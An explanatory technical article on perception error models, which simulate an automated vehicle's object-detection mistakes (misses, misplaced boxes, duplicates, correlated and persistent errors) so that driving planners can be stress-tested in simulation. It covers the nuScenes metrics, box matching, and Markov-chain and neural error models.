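# Perception error models as stand-ins for object detectors when stress-testing driving planners

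## What is a perception error model, and why use one in place of the detector?

A perception error model (PEM) is a model of the mistakes an automated vehicle makes in locating the objects around it. In simulation, the model takes the true position of each car, cyclist and pedestrian, rather than camera images or laser scans, and returns a list of objects that a particular detector might have reported, with some objects missing, some misplaced and some that do not exist. The list goes to the vehicle's planner, the module that chooses its path and speed, and engineers observe whether the planner still drives safely.

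Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2020) proposed the method in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, citing a March 2018 accident in which an experimental automated vehicle killed a jaywalking pedestrian in poor light. They read the official investigation as showing that the vehicle's decision making was not robust against realistic perception errors. They concluded that it makes little sense to call either perception or decision making adequate on its own. For example, a detector that loses a pedestrian for half a second may be good enough for a cautious planner but not for a fast one.

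### From sensors to a planned path

The method requires a modular driving system, in which each stage passes its result to the next in a fixed format. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) produce images, radar returns and clouds of 3D points. A 3D object detector, today usually a neural network, turns this raw data into boxes. Each box has a centre position, a length, width and height, a heading, usually a velocity, and a confidence score for each class, such as car or pedestrian. A tracker then links the boxes that belong to the same object from one frame to the next.

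The planner comes last. In the system tested in *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll et al., 2025), it takes four inputs: the boxes, a bird's-eye map, the vehicle's own speed and a command to go straight, left or right. The system has no tracker, so the boxes go directly from detector to planner. The planner returns a series of waypoints for the next three seconds. It has no access to the images, so if the list of boxes leaves out a pedestrian, it plans as if the road at that spot were empty.

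### The definition

The standard notation comes from Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*. The true world W is a set of n objects, and the perceived world W̃ is the set of m objects on the list. S stands for the sensors, P for the perception software and DP for the driving policy, which is their name for the planner. The vehicle's response R then follows in two steps:

W̃ = P(S(W)) = S&P(W) = W + E

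R = DP(W̃) = DP(W + E)

E is the error. The plus sign is shorthand, since n and m can differ and one cannot literally add an error to an object that is absent from the list. A perception error model is any function that approximates the whole chain from the world to the list:

PEM(W) ≈ S&P(W)

The target detector is the detector the model imitates. Proxy detections are the lists the model produces. The ground truth is the true state, whether it comes from human annotators or the simulator's records.

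Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, describe the same substitution from the simulator's side. Ordinarily a simulator renders a sensor reading x from its world state, a detector f processes x, and a planner g acts on the result. Their surrogate f̃ skips both the rendering and the detector. Its input s̃ consists of a few salient variables: each object's position, speed, size and category, and how much of it other objects hide. The requirement is

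g(f̃(s̃)) ≈ g(f(x))

Here, the proxy and the detector are compared by how the vehicle behaves after the planner has used their outputs. The proxy's list need not match the detector's box for box, as long as the vehicle does much the same thing with either.

Most perception error models are random, so the same scene can yield a different list of detected objects on each draw, whereas a trained detector normally gives the same output for the same image. The randomness represents the effect of everything the salient variables leave out, such as glare, the colour of a coat or the texture of the background. These can make two scenes with identical geometry look quite different to a camera, and the model has to account for both appearances.

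### Kinds of error

Suppose that the vehicle approaches a van parked at the kerb. The table sets the true scene beside a faulty list.

| Ground truth | Object list | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Parked van, 12 m ahead | Van at 12 m and another van at 15 m | False positive |
| Pedestrian stepping out from behind the van | Nothing | False negative |
| Cyclist, 25 m ahead | Pedestrian, 25 m ahead | Misclassification |
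| Oncoming car at 40 m, moving at 10 m/s | Car at 41.5 m, moving at 7 m/s | Regression error |

The second van is a false positive because only one van exists. Such duplicates are common in camera-based detectors, which estimate direction better than depth. Hanselmann and colleagues describe the duplicates as spread along the line of sight. A regression error can affect an object's position, size, heading or velocity.

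Perception errors differ a good deal in their consequences. Missing a pedestrian may cause a death, while misclassifying a cyclist may have no effect if the vehicle would have braked for either class of object. Errors can also differ in timing even when the average detection rate is the same, as with a box that flickers on and off every other frame and one that vanishes for two seconds. Piazzoni and colleagues (2023) therefore treat the way errors change over time as a separate category.

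How an error is categorized in the table depends on a cut-off distance. To count errors, an algorithm first has to decide which listed box belongs to which real object, and it matches them only if they are close enough. Piazzoni and colleagues allow a match at up to 10 m. The most widely used benchmark measures regression errors only on matches within 2 m. A car reported 5 m from its true position counts as one regression error under the first rule, and as a false negative plus a false positive under the second.

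### nuScenes and its detection score

That benchmark is nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives from Boston and Singapore. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) selected 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded by cars carrying six cameras, five radars and one lidar. Human annotators drew 3D boxes around the objects in two frames from each second of recording, which gives about 40,000 annotated frames. The annotations also include a visibility level, the share of each object that is visible from the vehicle, which makes the dataset convenient for error modelling. Researchers usually report results on a validation portion of 150 scenes, which has 6,019 annotated frames according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026).

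nuScenes contains about five and a half hours of driving, so very rare detector failures may not occur in it even once. The team also picked the scenes by hand for being interesting, with dense traffic, construction sites and jaywalkers, so error rates on nuScenes don't represent those on an average journey.

The main measure of a detector is average precision (AP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting a box raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP is the normalised area under the precision-recall curve, excluding the region where precision or recall is below 10%. In nuScenes, a box matches if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre on the ground plane. The benchmark averages AP over four distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m) and ten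 object classes to get the mean average precision (mAP).

AP does not measure whether a matched box has the right speed or heading. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) therefore adds five error terms, each averaged over the matched boxes: position (in metres), size, heading (in radians), velocity (in metres per second) and attributes, such as whether a person is sitting or standing.

NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

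The sum runs over the five errors, so mAP makes up half of the score. PointPillars, which uses lidar, and MonoDIS, which uses camera images, are two detectors from 2019 with nearly the same mAP, 30.5% and 30.4%. But the velocity error of MonoDIS averaged 1.55 m/s, against 0.32 m/s for PointPillars. An error above 1 adds nothing to the score, so MonoDIS scored zero for velocity. Its position error was also larger, and its NDS was 38.4%, against 45.3% for PointPillars. mAP alone does not show that a planner would receive very different lists from these two detectors. NDS has its own limitation, since an error on a car parked behind the vehicle lowers the score as much as the same error on a car of the same class directly in front.

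### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Planner tests come in two forms. In an open-loop test, the planner's choices do not change what the other road users do. In the simplest version, the planner receives the object list from a single frame of a recorded drive and proposes a path. The tester then checks whether that path would hit any other road user, given where they actually were over the next few seconds. The vehicle never follows the path, and the next frame comes from the recording. Hanselmann and colleagues test their planner this way on nuScenes.

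In a closed-loop test, the simulated world responds to the vehicle at every step. If the vehicle brakes, its next object list reflects its new position, and in better simulators the car behind brakes too. One complete simulated drive is called a rollout. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replaying recorded data to stepping into a video, where the traffic moves but does not react to the vehicle. The company calls open-loop simulation insufficient for this reason.

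A single-frame test cannot show how the effects of a perception error develop over time. A pedestrian missed in one frame may be detected in the next, in time for the planner to brake. A small error may also cause a small swerve that puts the vehicle where the next error does real harm.

### Three ways to test a planner

The first way is to drive on real roads, where everything is real, including the perception errors. But dangerous moments are rare, and testers can't repeat one exactly and aren't allowed to create one deliberately around the public. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles and still says it is impossible to find every edge case on the road. Waymo is describing its own programme, though few others have driven enough to dispute the claim.

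A simulator can avoid the danger by computing what the cameras and lidar would record and passing the result to the real detector. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, works this way. Piazzoni and colleagues (2023) object that this is computationally demanding, because a simulated camera has to produce images at the full resolution and frame rate of the real one. Sadeghi and colleagues add that running the detector also takes a lot of computation, so faster graphics would remove only part of the load.

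The other objection is that a detector may make different mistakes on rendered images than on real ones, so the planner's crashes in simulation would be partly due to the graphics. *NeuralSRender* (2026) provides some evidence that realism matters. A standard 2D detector trained only on raw CARLA images reached an AP of 16.7 on real photographs, and 19.4 when a video model first made the training images look more real. This doesn't show how much the result of a planner test would change, because such a test does the reverse and runs a detector trained on real images on rendered ones. The reported comparison also has no detector trained on real data as a baseline.

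Developers of newer simulators have responded by no longer drawing scenes by hand. Some reconstruct a recorded street from its own sensor data, often by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small translucent blobs. Others use generative video models. Most of the recent tests feed the images to a network that plans directly from camera input, such as UniAD, and compare its behaviour on real and simulated images. In *DecoupleGS* (2026), UniAD's average path error was 0.76 m on real images and between 0.82 and 1.15 m on images from four neural simulators, with the paper's own simulator closest to the real figure. *Cam2Sim* (2026) put Gaussian-splatting images into CARLA, and the resulting driving resembled real reference runs more closely than driving with CARLA's standard graphics did.

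Plans can have similar average errors and still differ in individual frames. In *FlowSim*, Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (2026) compared plans frame by frame over 3,858 nuScenes frames. When only the current images came from a reconstruction and the earlier ones were real, UniAD's three-second plan shifted by 0.31 m on average. When the earlier images were also reconstructed, as they would have to be in a long closed-loop run, the average shift was 0.61 m, and 1.19 m at the end of the plan. The detected boxes' overlap with the boxes from real images also fell from 0.75 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. Wu and colleagues are promoting a rival method that doesn't use images, so they have an interest in showing a gap, but they also report that their method did worse than rendered images at the shortest horizon, with a shift of 0.53 m.

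Generative simulators are now fast enough for closed-loop use, but they need powerful hardware. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), NVIDIA's video model produces 68 frames per second for one camera on a single GB300, a current data-centre processor, and up to 105 per second for four cameras on sixteen of them. NVIDIA also reports that four driving models kept their ranking when it replaced an older simulator with the new one. This was a mild test because three of the four were the same model with four, two or one cameras, the fourth was derived from OmniDreams, and the reference results came from a reconstruction of recorded drives rather than from a vehicle on the road. *Point as Skeleton* (2026) notes that some of the most advanced systems, including Waymo's own world model, are closed to outsiders.

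The objection that rendered images are unrealistic is weaker than it was in 2020, when it rested on game-style graphics. The objection that rendering takes too much compute has held up better. The error model of Hanselmann and colleagues produces proxy detections for about 190 scenes per second on one Titan Xp, an old consumer graphics card. An error model also lets the tester hold the scene fixed and draw a thousand different object lists for it, or search for the most damaging one, which is hard to do with a renderer. Innes and Ramamoorthy, whose 2022 study of emergency braking is summarised by Piazzoni and colleagues (2023), argue that photorealism is unnecessary as long as the planner's simulated input has the same error distribution as the real input.

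That condition is demanding. A renderer keeps the real detector in the loop, where it can fail in ways nobody foresaw, whereas an error model produces only the kinds of error its builders designed it to produce. Piazzoni and colleagues call this the main limitation of their approach, and their own model generates no false positives. They argue that a renderer only postpones the work, because someone still has to check whether the false positives it provokes are realistic, which requires a model of real ones. This seems right, but it makes the two methods equal on that point rather than favouring the error model. An error model is also specific to its detector. If the detector changes, engineers have to collect new detections and refit the model, although they can then use the fitted model to test many planners.

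### What ground-truth benchmarks leave out

Many planner tests give the planner the true object list, without using rendered images or an error model. Hanselmann and colleagues observe that most research on planners trained on recorded human driving assumes this setting and focuses on how closely the planned path follows the human one. In Piazzoni's notation, such a benchmark measures DP(W), while the vehicle on the road executes DP(W + E).

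Tests with perfect positions and tests with position errors may rank planners differently. Suppose one planner passes parked cars with 40 cm to spare and another leaves a metre. With perfect positions both are safe, and the first may score better if the human drivers in the data also passed close to parked cars. With a position error of half a metre, the first scrapes the car. Learned planners are also often brittle on inputs unlike their training data, and a planner trained only on correct object lists has had no practice with a list that includes the same van twice. Hanselmann and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate planner on the output of each detector they studied, so each planner's training data included its detector's ordinary noise.

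Moving to a closed loop does not fix the problem, because the planner still receives a perfect list of objects at every step, even though the simulated traffic may respond to its actions. The fix is to change that input, which can take little engineering. Piazzoni and colleagues (2023) added their model to an existing simulator, SVL, as an extra sensor. It sends the true list to a short Python program, and the planner gets back the list with errors.

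## How is a simple error model fitted to a detector?

Engineers run the detector on recordings in which they know the true objects, and match its boxes to those objects. For each object, they record whether the detector missed it and, if not, how far off the box was. They then fit a probability distribution to these errors. The distribution may have only two or three parameters, or it may be a small neural network. Engineers collect and match the data in much the same way for both, and their choices in these steps change the fitted errors a good deal.

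### Collecting the detections

Piazzoni and colleagues (2023) used only public material. They replayed the nuScenes scenes to the perception module of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, using a separate program for each type of sensor, and logged the object lists it produced. They also converted the human annotations to Apollo's format, which gave them a true list and a perceived list of objects for every half second of driving. The result describes a hypothetical vehicle that combines Apollo's software with the nuScenes sensors. They could also model other vehicles by withholding some of the sensor data. They fitted one model to the front camera alone, one to the lidar alone, and one to camera, lidar and radar together.

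Sadeghi and colleagues (2021) collected their detections in the CARLA simulator, from drives of about ten minutes each. The simulator provides the true state without extra work, but the model is fitted to the detector's errors on simulated laser scans, which may differ from its errors on the road.

The error model should be fitted to recordings that the detector was not trained on, because detectors make fewer mistakes on their training data. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) ran BEVFusion, a camera and lidar detector, on the nuScenes validation scenes, which it had not been trained on. They fitted the error model to the first 90% of those scenes and kept the rest for testing it. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) trained the image detector YOLO on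 KITTI, an older collection of street images, and fitted their model to its results on 37,498 labelled KITTI objects. Any overlap between the training images and those used for fitting would make the detector look better than it is on unfamiliar streets.

The recordings should also resemble the scenes of the planned test. For example, *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compares a detector's full mode with a mode that uses small images. A detection profile fitted to 46,469 KITTI objects predicted a difference in recall of 0.34 between the two modes, but the difference was 0.12 on the driving benchmark's own images.

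### Matching boxes to objects

The matching algorithm starts from the distance between every true object and every box. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), two common measures are the distance between the centres on the ground and intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total distance, and a threshold rules out pairs that are too far apart. Unpaired true objects count as misses, and unpaired boxes count as false positives.

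The Hungarian algorithm chooses all the pairs together, which matters when objects are close to each other. Suppose two parked cars are at 30 m and 33 m, and a detector that overestimates depth reports them at 32 m and 36 m. A greedy rule that accepts the closest pair first would match the car at 33 m to the box at 32 m. The remaining car at 30 m and box at 36 m are 6 m apart, so with a threshold of 4 m they would count as a miss and a false positive. The Hungarian algorithm matches the nearer car to the nearer box and the farther car to the farther box, giving two detections with errors of 2 m and 3 m. Hanselmann and colleagues use both methods. They match detections to true objects greedily, then use the Hungarian algorithm to assign the leftover boxes to spare slots in their model, because the model must also learn false positives.

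The threshold has an even more direct effect. In an invented example, a detector reports a box near a car in ten frames, at distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 3 and 6 m from the car's true position. The last box may well belong to something else. The table gives the detection rate and root-mean-square position error that one would fit to these frames.

| Largest distance allowed for a match | Fitted detection rate | Fitted position error |
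|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 80% | 0.5 m |
| 4 m | 90% | 1.1 m |
| 10 m | 100% | 2.2 m |

With the strict rule, the model misses the car in one frame out of five and otherwise places it accurately. With the loose rule, it never misses the car, but the positions it gives vary by several metres. The two versions test a planner differently, because the first may require sudden braking and the second may put a parked car in the vehicle's lane. A Gaussian also fits the errors from the loose rule badly. With a standard deviation of 2.2 m, it puts about 29% of errors between 1 m and 2 m, where the data have none.

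IoU depends on the object's size and shape. KITTI requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars. At that threshold, with boxes seen from above, a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide fails to match if its detected box is off by 0.8 m lengthways or 0.32 m sideways. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* argues for a less restrictive distance threshold, on the grounds that a vehicle can often respond safely to a misplaced object. Sadeghi and colleagues nevertheless used IoU as the matching cost in 2021.

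Piazzoni and colleagues warn that any parameter of the matching step will affect the error model. No fixed threshold seems to give sensible pairings everywhere. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* cites studies that tuned the matching to agree with human judgement, which gave better pairings but made it harder to understand how the algorithm chose them. Anyone who publishes an error model should at least state the matching rule, because the miss rate means little without it.

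### Fixed noise and a constant miss rate

The simplest model treats all objects alike. If the detector missed 2,000 of 10,000 objects, the model drops each object with probability p = 0.2. It moves the remaining ones by a random offset:

x̃ = x + e, with e ~ N(μ, σ²)

Here x is the true position, x̃ is the reported position, and N is a Gaussian (normal) distribution. The maximum-likelihood estimates of μ and σ, which are the values that make the recorded data most probable, are the mean and standard deviation of the recorded offsets.

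Sadeghi and colleagues (2021) used only the offsets from this model as a baseline, called Gaussian Fuzzer, which perturbs positions and velocities but never drops an object. For velocity they chose a Student-t distribution, which resembles a Gaussian but produces large errors more often. Innes and Ramamoorthy used only the model's constant detection probability as one of their baselines.

A tester can also set the noise by hand. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* did this with standard deviations of up to 12% of an object's distance and up to 1.5° in its direction. Such a model is useful for finding how much error a planner can tolerate, though it doesn't imitate any particular detector.

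A constant miss rate is inaccurate because detectors do much worse at a distance, where an object fills fewer pixels and returns fewer laser points. If a detector misses 2% of nearby cars and 38% of distant ones, and the dataset has equal numbers of both, the fitted rate is 20%. The model then drops nearby cars ten times as often as the real detector does, and distant cars about half as often. The planner may crash in simulation because a car vanished 8 m ahead, an error the real detector would hardly ever make.

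### Zones, visibility and a Markov chain

Piazzoni and colleagues let the errors depend on where an object is and how much of it is visible. They divide the ground around the vehicle into 30° sectors and rings 10 m wide, and use the four visibility levels of nuScenes: 0–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100%. Each combination of sector, ring and visibility level is a cell with its own parameters.

In each cell, a two-state Markov chain decides whether the object appears on the list. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The states here are detected (1) and missed (0), and the chain has two free probabilities: a₁₁, that a detected object stays detected in the next frame, and a₀₁, that a missed object is recovered. Without smoothing, one can estimate both by counting:

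aₖₗ = (changes from state k to state l in this cell) / (all changes from state k in this cell)

A change from a state to itself counts too. If the object is detected, the model adds an error to its range r and its angle θ:

ε_r = r̃ / r

ε_θ = θ̃ − θ

(ε_r, ε_θ) ~ N(μ, Σ)

The range error is a ratio, so the same parameters give a larger error in metres at the far side of a cell than at the near side. The Gaussian has two means, two standard deviations and one correlation. The chain adds two probabilities, so each cell has seven parameters.

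The number of cells grows quickly. A grid reaching out to 100 m would have 12 × 10 × 4 = 480 cells and 3,360 parameters, and some cells would contain hardly any data. If only three cars ever passed through a cell and the detector kept track of all three, counting would give no chance at all of losing a car there. Piazzoni and colleagues therefore smooth each of the seven parameters with a conditional autoregressive model, a method from spatial statistics that suits maps of quantities such as pollution:

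y_c | neighbours ~ N(α Σₙ b_cn yₙ, 1/τ)

Here y_c is the parameter's value in cell c, the sum runs over the other cells, and b_cn marks which of them are neighbours, meaning that they share an edge with c and have the same visibility level. α scales the influence of the neighbours, and τ sets how closely the cell's value must match theirs. A cell without data takes the average of its neighbours, while a cell with plenty of data keeps the value its own data support.

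Smoothing assumes that the detector's performance changes gradually from zone to zone. This is reasonable for distance but less so at the edge of a camera's field of view, where performance drops abruptly. If a cell just outside the edge has little data, smoothing could cause the model to predict detections there based on the cell just inside.

The fitted grids can be easily read as maps of each sensor set's coverage. Straight ahead, the camera-only model's detection rate falls more slowly with distance than the other two models' rates. The full sensor set does better than lidar alone beyond 30 m but makes only partial use of the camera at longer distances.

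At each simulation step, the model looks up each object's cell, draws its next detection state and, if the object is detected, draws its position error. A pedestrian who walks behind a van moves from a high-visibility cell to a low-visibility one, which raises the chance of losing the pedestrian. All other properties of a detected object, including its size, stay correct.

### A car at 35 metres

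An example with invented numbers shows what the chain adds. Suppose a car is 35 m ahead in full view. The recordings for its cell contain 1,000 cases in which the detector found a car in one frame. It found the car again in the next frame in 950 of them, so the chance of staying detected is 0.95. In another 170 cases, the detector missed the car in the first frame. It found the car in the next frame in 51 of these, so the chance of recovery is 0.30.

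In the long run, the detector finds the car in this share of frames:

a₀₁ / (a₀₁ + 1 − a₁₁) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 0.86

A gap in detection has a 0.30 chance of ending at each new frame, so it lasts 1 / 0.30 ≈ 3.3 frames on average. If detections were independent from frame to frame, with the same overall rate of 0.86, the average gap would last 1 / 0.86 ≈ 1.2 frames.

| | Markov chain | Independent misses |
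|---|---|---|
| Frames with the car detected | 86% | 86% |
| Average gap | 3.3 frames (1.7 s) | 1.2 frames (0.6 s) |
| Gaps of four frames or more, per 1,000 frames | 15 | 0.4 |

The times assume two frames per second, as in the nuScenes annotations. The two models have the same recall, but the chain produces about forty times as many gaps of four frames or more. A four-frame gap lasts two seconds, during which the vehicle covers 28 m at 50 km/h, most of the distance to the car.

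Suppose the range error has a standard deviation of 2%, which is 0.7 m at 35 m, and the angle error has a standard deviation of 0.5°, or about 0.3 m sideways. The model draws new errors independently in every frame, so the reported distance changes by about 1 m (0.7 m × √2) from one frame to the next even if the car stays exactly 35 m away. A tracker that calculated speed from two successive positions would be wrong by about 2 m/s. A real detector may well misjudge the car's depth in the same way for a second or more, which would shift its reported position without making it jump between frames.

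Annotations at 2 Hz also make short detection gaps hard to measure. A gap of 0.2 s falls between two annotated frames 60% of the time and goes unrecorded. Otherwise it covers one annotated frame, as do most gaps of 0.6 s, so the two look the same in the data. The difference matters because a tracker can often bridge a short gap but not a long one.

Simulators usually run faster than 2 Hz. If a tester applied the probabilities 0.95 and 0.30 ten times a second, the average gap would shrink from 1.7 s to 0.33 s. Converting the chain to 10 Hz gives probabilities of about 0.988 and 0.071 and an average gap of 1.4 s. This is still shorter than 1.7 s because the faster chain includes brief recoveries between the annotated frames. The conversion assumes that the detector follows the same kind of chain between those frames, which a tester cannot confirm from the data.

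### Earlier models of errors over time

*Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) reviews three earlier sensor models that deal with persistent position errors. Mitra and colleagues treated the offsets of 2D boxes on KITTI as a time series and predicted each offset from the previous ones, and a nonlinear version fitted better than a linear one. Zec and colleagues used a hidden Markov model in which the error also depends on the motion of the vehicle and of the objects around it. Arnelid and colleagues replaced this with a recurrent generative network, which reproduced long-lasting errors better.

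Krajewski and colleagues instead got their ground truth from drones, which recorded the true positions of the vehicles that a lidar system was detecting. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that most of this work relied on private data, so outsiders could not compare the models. Zec and Arnelid were able to compare theirs because they had used the same recordings.

### Neural networks that treat each object separately

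A grid becomes impractical when the errors depend on more than position and visibility. Splitting the 480 cells by six object classes would give 2,880, and adding speed or heading would multiply that number again. A neural network can instead take an object's salient variables as numbers, without dividing them into cells, and return the parameters of that object's error distribution. Its estimate for one object also uses data from similar objects, so it needs no explicit smoothing.

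The network of Sadeghi and colleagues (2021) takes an object's position, orientation, velocity, rate of turn, size and percentage of occlusion. It returns a detection probability q, and a mean and standard deviation for the reported position along each of two axes. To produce a proxy detection, the model first decides whether the object is detected, using a Bernoulli draw with probability q. If it is, the model draws the reported position from a Gaussian with the predicted means and standard deviations.

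Training adjusts the network to maximise the log-likelihood of the recorded detections:

log L = Σᵢ [ log p(dᵢ | sᵢ) + 1{dᵢ = 1} · log p(x̃ᵢ, ỹᵢ | sᵢ) ]

For object i, sᵢ stands for the salient variables, dᵢ is 1 if the detector found the object and 0 if it did not, and x̃ᵢ and ỹᵢ are the reported coordinates. The first term is log q for a detected object and log(1 − q) for a missed one. If the network gives q = 0.9, a detection contributes −0.1 and a miss −2.3, so confident predictions that turn out wrong lower the total sharply. The factor 1{dᵢ = 1} removes the second term for missed objects, which have no reported position. For a detected object, the second term is

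log p(x̃, ỹ | s) = −(x̃ − μₓ)² / 2σₓ² − (ỹ − μ_y)² / 2σ_y² − log(σₓσ_y) − log 2π

If σ is too small, the squared errors dominate and lower the likelihood. If it is too large, the term log(σₓσ_y) does so instead. The network thereby learns how uncertain the position is in each situation as well as what the average error is. (The 2021 paper omits the constant and prints the other terms with the opposite sign. This looks like a slip, since it describes training as maximising the log-likelihood.)

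In a second version of the model, Sadeghi and colleagues added the object's class and, for vehicles, the make and model. Their recordings contained more distant vehicles than near ones, so they sampled the training data to balance the distances. Without this step, the network would have learned mostly from distant vehicles, which matter least to the planner.

Innes and Ramamoorthy predict only whether the detector finds an object, and a detected car keeps its true position. This is enough for the braking system they test, which depends only on whether there is an obstacle within 10 m. Their network has three layers of 20 units. Its 14 inputs include the vehicle's type, location and rotation, and whether it is unobstructed, partly hidden or mostly hidden.

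The 2023 model of Sadeghi and colleagues replaces the two independent Gaussians with a multivariate Student-t distribution. The network outputs the distribution's centre, a scale matrix that allows the errors along the two axes to be correlated, and the degrees of freedom, which control how common large errors are. With three degrees of freedom, an error in one coordinate exceeds four times the scale about once in 36 draws, whereas a Gaussian error exceeds four standard deviations about once in 16,000. When a detector is usually accurate but occasionally far off, as in the ten frames above, a Gaussian either makes the ordinary errors too large or makes the large ones almost impossible. A Student-t can fit both.

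### How occlusion enters the model

Occlusion, meaning how much of an object is hidden behind others, is the input that lets these models account for the rest of the scene. Two cyclists at the same distance may have very different chances of detection if one is behind a bus. Without occlusion as an input, the network can only give both the same intermediate chance, so it would miss the visible cyclist too often and the hidden one too rarely.

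The simulator has to calculate occlusion at every step, preferably by a faster method than full rendering. In 2021, Sadeghi and colleagues traced the rays of a coarse simulated lidar and measured the proportion that ended in the object's box. Even this took about 0.06 s of each 0.087 s simulation step.

Sadeghi and colleagues' less compute-intensive method, from 2023, uses a top-down view. It represents each object as an arc, defined by the range of directions the object covers and its shortest distance from the vehicle. It then sorts the arcs by distance and returns the largest share of each arc that any single closer arc covers. If one van hides the left half of a car and another hides the right half, the method therefore returns 50%, although none of the car is visible. It also ignores height, so a low sports car can count as hiding a lorry. Sadeghi and colleagues call the result a low-fidelity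 pseudo-occlusion and do not expect it to match what any particular sensor would measure.

The chosen measure has to mean the same thing in the recordings and in the simulator. A model fitted to human visibility labels may be inaccurate if the simulator supplies arc overlaps, because 50% on one scale need not correspond to 50% on the other.

### What these models omit

The fixed-noise models, Piazzoni's grid and the per-object networks all process the true objects one by one. They can drop or move an object but cannot add one, so they produce no false positives. Sadeghi and colleagues (2021) explain that this is hard to fix because false positives often come from things that are not road users, such as street furniture, and the salient variables contain no information about them. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025), which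 presents a fast substitute for lidar detection, still leaves this to future work. It suggests adding candidate objects based on experience of where false positives tend to occur.

Modeling each object separately also treats the errors as independent of each other once the inputs are fixed. But low sun may hide a whole group of pedestrians at once. If a detector misses each of three pedestrians in 10% of frames, and the misses are independent, it misses all three in one frame out of 1,000. If every miss comes from glare that hides all three together, it misses them all in one frame out of ten. Hanselmann and colleagues describe such correlated errors in modern detectors, and models of whole scenes, including their own, aim to reproduce them.

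Some shared causes of error could become inputs to the model. Innes and Ramamoorthy note that their data lacks factors such as the time of day, the weather and reflections from the road, and they expect that an industrial project would employ annotators to record them. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* suggests fitting separate models for day and night, though this would leave less data for each.

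The per-object networks described here also lack the Markov chain's memory, because they make a new draw in every frame. Some errors still persist through the inputs, since a car that stays half hidden keeps a high chance of being missed. But a camera that misses a black car at night will probably miss it again in the next frame, and the network can't reproduce that link because it has no record of the first miss.

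Long gaps can be far more likely when misses are correlated. Innes and Ramamoorthy consider a detector that is right 99% of the time and causes a crash only if it misses an obstacle in 20 consecutive images. They put the probability at 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, assuming the misses are independent. The probability rises to 0.01 × 0.7¹⁹, or about 1 in 88,000, in a Markov chain with the same 99% detection rate and a 30% chance of detecting the obstacle in the image after a miss.

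## How can an error model reproduce false detections and scene-wide errors?

Per-object models leave out errors such as a nonexistent second car detected behind a real one, a litter bin detected as a pedestrian, or a row of parked cars whose detected headings are all off by the same angle. To reproduce these errors, a model has to process the whole scene and be able to return boxes that match no real object.

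Duplicate cars have their origin in the geometry of a camera. A point x metres to the right and d metres ahead appears in the image at the horizontal position

u = f · x / d + c

where f and c are constants of the camera. Doubling both x and d leaves u unchanged, and the same holds for the vertical position, so all points along one line of sight appear at the same pixel. The object's size in the image narrows down the distance, but not exactly. *OBMO* (2022) gives the example of two cars that fill the same box in the image although one is 2% larger. If the smaller car is 40 m away, the larger one is 40.8 m away. A detector that misjudges a car's real size by 10% will therefore misjudge its distance by about 4 m.

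This accounts for a misplaced box but not for a duplicate. *Ray Denoising* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces duplicates to the way many camera detectors search for objects. These detectors start with many candidate boxes and compare each with the image features where it would appear. Candidates at different depths along one line of sight draw on the same features, so several of them may be detected as the same car. Non-maximum suppression, a common clean-up step, deletes the lower-scoring of two boxes that overlap strongly, but boxes several metres apart hardly overlap. When Liu and colleagues used the annotations to delete these duplicates from the output of StreamPETR, a camera detector, its mAP rose by 5.4%. Their training method, which teaches a detector to reject such boxes, raised mAP by 1.9%, so an error model fitted to the original StreamPETR would produce too many duplicates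 for the retrained detector.

Errors shared by a group of objects are a separate problem. Hanselmann and colleagues show a per-object model failing to reproduce a detector's heading errors for cars in a parking area. Suppose a detector reports all five cars in a row as rotated slightly clockwise in half of its frames and slightly anticlockwise in the other half. A model that draws each car's error independently will rotate all five the same way in only one frame out of 16 on average. In the rest, the planner receives mixed headings that the detector would never report.

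### Detecting the detector's boxes

*Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats imitating a detector as a detection task. Its model, ContextNoise, turns the true scene into a stack of simple images seen from above. A neural network then uses these images to predict the boxes that the real system would have reported.

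The real system in the study was PnPNet, which detects objects with lidar and predicts their paths for the next three seconds. Some of the images show where the objects of each class were over the past half second, are now and will be over the next three seconds. Others show the lane boundaries, the drivable surface and the areas hidden from the vehicle. Each pixel covers about 16 cm. The network is convolutional, which means it applies the same small filters at every position and combines the results over larger and larger areas. A car's box can therefore depend on the van beside it and on the road layout.

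The network returns a score and a box for each cell of a coarser grid, whose cells are about 0.6 m wide. On nuScenes, where the images cover 100 m by 100 m, this makes 160 × 160 = 25,600 candidate boxes, and non-maximum suppression then removes overlapping ones. A cell can produce a box whether or not it contains a true object, so the model needs no separate mechanism for false positives. A second part of the network predicts a path for each box, so it can also reproduce errors such as predicting that a turning car will go straight.

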